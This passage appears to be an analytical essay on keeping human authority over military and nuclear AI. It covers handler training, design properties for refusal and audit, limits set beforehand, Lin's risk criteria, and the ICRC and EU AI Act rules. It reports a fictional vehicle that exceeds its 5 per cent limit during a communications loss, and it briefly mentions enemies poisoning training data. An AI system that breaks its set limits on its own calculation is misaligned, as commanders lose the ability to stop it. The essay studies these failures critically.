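Wood's example of a failure that explanation would not have prevented is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. He blames failures of teamwork between the crew, their Aegis combat system and other units. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending, so the crew already had the information they needed but did not use it properly.

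Wood's example of someone who has learned to predict a system is the handler of a working dog. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his Labrador, Buddy, including one that means food is near and the lead has to go on. He could describe the signs to a stranger, but "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who does not know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist may understand dogs much better in general and still be worse at predicting Buddy.

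### Handlers for machines

In 2026 Wood turned this comparison into a proposal he calls humans-as-handlers. The handler joins while developers are still training the model. She learns what data they use, sees the mistakes the model makes, and tries to trick it into making more. In the field, an officer can order her to use the system, but she must judge whether using it would be lawful, and she must halt a strike that would put too many civilians at risk. Afterwards she helps repair the system and has some say over retraining. She is responsible for what the system does, just as a dog handler is responsible for a dog she lets off the lead.

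Wood's proposal could meet two of the conditions well, because a handler who has spent months trying to break a model should know many of its weaknesses, and refusing is part of her job. But he supports it with analogies and the experience of pilots and tank crews, not with trials. He concedes that even owners who know their pets well do not always predict their behavior, and that handlers would also need some technical knowledge. He says only experiments can settle whether explanations would improve or dull a handler's instincts.

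Wood acknowledges that machines differ from dogs in several ways. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, while a fault in a networked model can affect many weapons at once, and an enemy may have caused it by poisoning the training data. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Among other things, he suggests training handlers with the AI program and installing it in a vehicle only before a mission, so that they can treat the vehicle as expendable.

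A more serious difference is that a dog's limits are fairly stable, and its handler learns them over years, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight. Wei and Shu (2026) point out in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that even a beneficial update may change the kinds of error a model makes. Suppose a model is wrong once in a hundred detections, and its handler sees 50 detections a day but later learns the truth about only five of them. She will discover an error about every 20 days. If the supplier updates the model every month, she will see only one or two errors from each version. Her instincts could even mislead her, because she may still be watching for gravel when the new version's weakness is camouflage nets.

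Models do have one advantage over dogs, because an army can run a new model on its archive of footage and show the handler the frames where it disagrees with the old one. Nobody can test a new dog on everything the old one ever smelled. The army can also delay the update until the handler has worked through those frames. That would save much of Wood's proposal, but the model would improve more slowly. This could be a serious drawback in wartime, when the training data soon goes out of date and the army may have to retrain the model just when its handlers most need to know it well.

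### How far practical judgment can help

Wood and Rebera argue that trained judgment can make up for part of what people cannot know about an opaque system. They draw on Aristotle's view that people acquire good character more through practice than by learning rules. On this view, an experienced officer can see what matters in a situation without a checklist, and can use the same ability to notice when an AI system is close to the limit of what it can do.

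They nevertheless advise commanders not to deploy opaque systems, other things being equal. A commander should consider one if she would otherwise exhaust the judgment she needs for later decisions and no simpler system or colleague could relieve her. In their example, an enemy is massing forces, and a commander who can manage the present threat expects to be overwhelmed if a second front opens. She might let opaque software sort surveillance data or fire interceptors under conditions set beforehand. If she knows little about the software, she should restrict where and how long it operates. If she lacks the honesty or self-awareness to recognise her own limits, her superiors should not let her use it.

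This is sensible advice about when to switch a system on, but it relies on a tired commander to judge how tired she is. She would do better to decide while she is still rested how heavy the workload must get before she hands over a task.

Judgment is less useful for spotting a particular wrong output. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who studied intuition from opposing traditions, agreed in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy only in a regular environment where people have had enough practice and feedback to learn the patterns. An analyst who counts vehicles at a depot and hears the next morning whether she was right may develop a reliable feel for her model's mistakes. An officer who watches for a nuclear attack cannot, because she never sees the model handle a real one. An inspector could use the test with forty hidden scores to check whether an officer's instincts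 about the model are any good, but could not measure her virtue.

### Building authority into the system

Wei and Shu prefer to rely on the design of the system instead of on the officer's caution under pressure. They consider "human in the loop" too thin a safeguard and propose four properties:

- Authorised people can reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work.
- They can see which model, version, data and rules produced it.
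- Ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review.
- No output can directly trigger the use of force or another strategically important action.

Wei and Shu's immediate concern is dependence on suppliers. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disagreed over the company's limits on military uses of its models. Wei and Shu conclude that the state should own the software that routes tasks, keeps the logs and controls approval, so that it can replace a supplier's model or return to an earlier version. This would also keep a model unchanged long enough for Wood's handlers to learn it.

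An inspector could test some of these properties, for example by trying to make the system issue an order without anyone's approval. But Wei and Shu report no trials and withhold the internal workings of their design as trade secrets. The four properties also do not guarantee that anyone reviews an output properly, as the officers' accounts of Lavender suggest. Good design can make refusal easy, but it cannot create a second source of evidence. Sending ambiguous cases to a senior officer helps only if something marks them as ambiguous, and a confident wrong answer will not be marked. That officer may also have seen less of the evidence than the analyst.

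### Setting limits beforehand

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that human authority lies in the orders a machine receives before it acts. They reject "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, because direct supervision depends on radio links that an enemy can jam and gives up much of the speed that armies want from autonomy. Their alternative is based on mission command, in which commanders state the purpose and limits of a mission and let subordinates decide how to carry it out.

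In a fictional example, an unmanned vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify her and recommend what to do. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, which is within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but it is in a communications dead zone, so it takes the detour. The commander gets the message partway through the detour and approves.

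Hepworth and colleagues present this as initiative that a good human subordinate would show. That seems right for an ambulance, since waiting could have killed the soldier. But the vehicle went beyond its limit when nobody could stop it. If it had been carrying a gun, the commander would have needed a limit that held even when the software calculated that breaking it would serve her purpose. She would also have needed to specify what the vehicle should do when the link failed; for a weapon, the safest default is usually to hold fire.

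Limits also work only if the machine can detect when it is about to cross them. A vehicle can measure its position and journey time fairly reliably. "Attack only missile launchers" is a much weaker limit, because the machine would apply it using the same vision model whose errors the limit is supposed to contain. Prior limits are better suited to a ship's defence against incoming missiles, because speed and heading are easy to measure and people have little time to review each shot. When setting the limits, the commander still needs to know where the system fails, but she has more time then than during an attack.

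### Three nuclear uses compared

Lin's six criteria for lower-risk uses of AI, from *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, help show which uses can meet the conditions. The criteria have no common scale, so he advises policymakers to consider them together and treat an application as more sensible the more criteria it meets. The table applies them to software that predicts when missile parts will fail, software that combines sensor data for early warning, and software that recommends whether to launch.

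| Lower-risk feature | Predictive maintenance | Sensor fusion for warning | Launch recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Similar commercial products exist | Yes, for aircraft and factory machines | Partly, for tracking ordinary aircraft | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes, often days | Perhaps minutes | Perhaps minutes |
| A clear ground truth exists | Yes, engineers can inspect the part | For quiet days and test launches, but hardly for attacks | No |
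| Work can continue without the AI | Yes, on a fixed schedule | Only if officers still receive the separate sensor data | Yes, leaders have always decided without it |
| An independent safeguard can limit the damage | Yes, routine inspections | Only if someone checks before acting | Not after launch |

Predictive maintenance does well, but a model that wrongly passes a whole batch of parts could leave many missiles faulty at once. Engineers can guard against this by continuing to inspect some parts at random.

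If sensor fusion software adds its assessment to screens that still show the satellite and radar data separately, officers can compare them and carry on if the software stops working. If the software replaces those screens, it removes the officers' independent evidence and fails two more of Lin's criteria.

A launch recommendation clearly meets only one criterion, that leaders can manage without it. That is a good reason to leave it out. Counting criteria would be misleading, though, because a launch recommendation would be hardly any safer if companies began to sell similar products. An application whose mistakes are catastrophic and irreversible should need a very strong case, however many of the other criteria it meets.

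Lin also suggests that AI could strengthen human control. It could flag worrying information about people who work with nuclear weapons so that a human can review it, or help confirm someone's identity from the way they walk. These uses leave more time for checking, though a wrong flag could still harm an innocent person's career.

### What the rules require

The ICRC wants decision-support systems to support human decisions without hindering or replacing them. Besides the rule against attacking solely on a machine's output, it wants states to review the legality of these systems when they affect the use of weapons, enable cyber operations or form part of detention operations. It also warns that when several systems feed into one decision, an error in one can spread through the whole process. A reviewer at the end would then need to know the provenance of every step.

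Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

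These duties provide fairly well for knowledge of failures and the power to refuse. They do less to guarantee independent evidence, since two people may confirm a match by looking at the same blurred photograph. They also do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

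Even then, the Act will not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 may therefore cover a vision model that helps a city's police, but it does not cover an army's version of the same model. An army could still adopt the article's requirements as a minimum standard for its own purchases.

### When a decision cannot meet the conditions

Some decisions cannot meet the five conditions, however well an army trains its staff. A leader who has five minutes and a single merged assessment lacks time and independent evidence, and nobody can tell him how often the software would be wrong in a real attack. An officer who receives a forecast that a militia will attack on Thursday may have time to check the forecast but no evidence to check it against. A headquarters that processes a thousand targets a day might meet the conditions by hiring more reviewers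 or striking fewer targets. If it will do neither, its reviewers do not have real authority over most of what they approve.

The remaining choice is to keep the system out of that decision. Withholding the power to act is not enough, because a recommendation can still influence the leader through a staff summary. In nuclear warning, a state could use AI to find faulty sensors and predict when equipment will need maintenance, but give officers the satellite and radar data separately and exclude any machine judgment about whether to launch. The state might lose some speed and occasionally a correct insight. If its leaders cannot accept that loss because they would have to launch within minutes, they would do better to change the forces or plans that create that deadline than to rely on a recommendation they cannot check.
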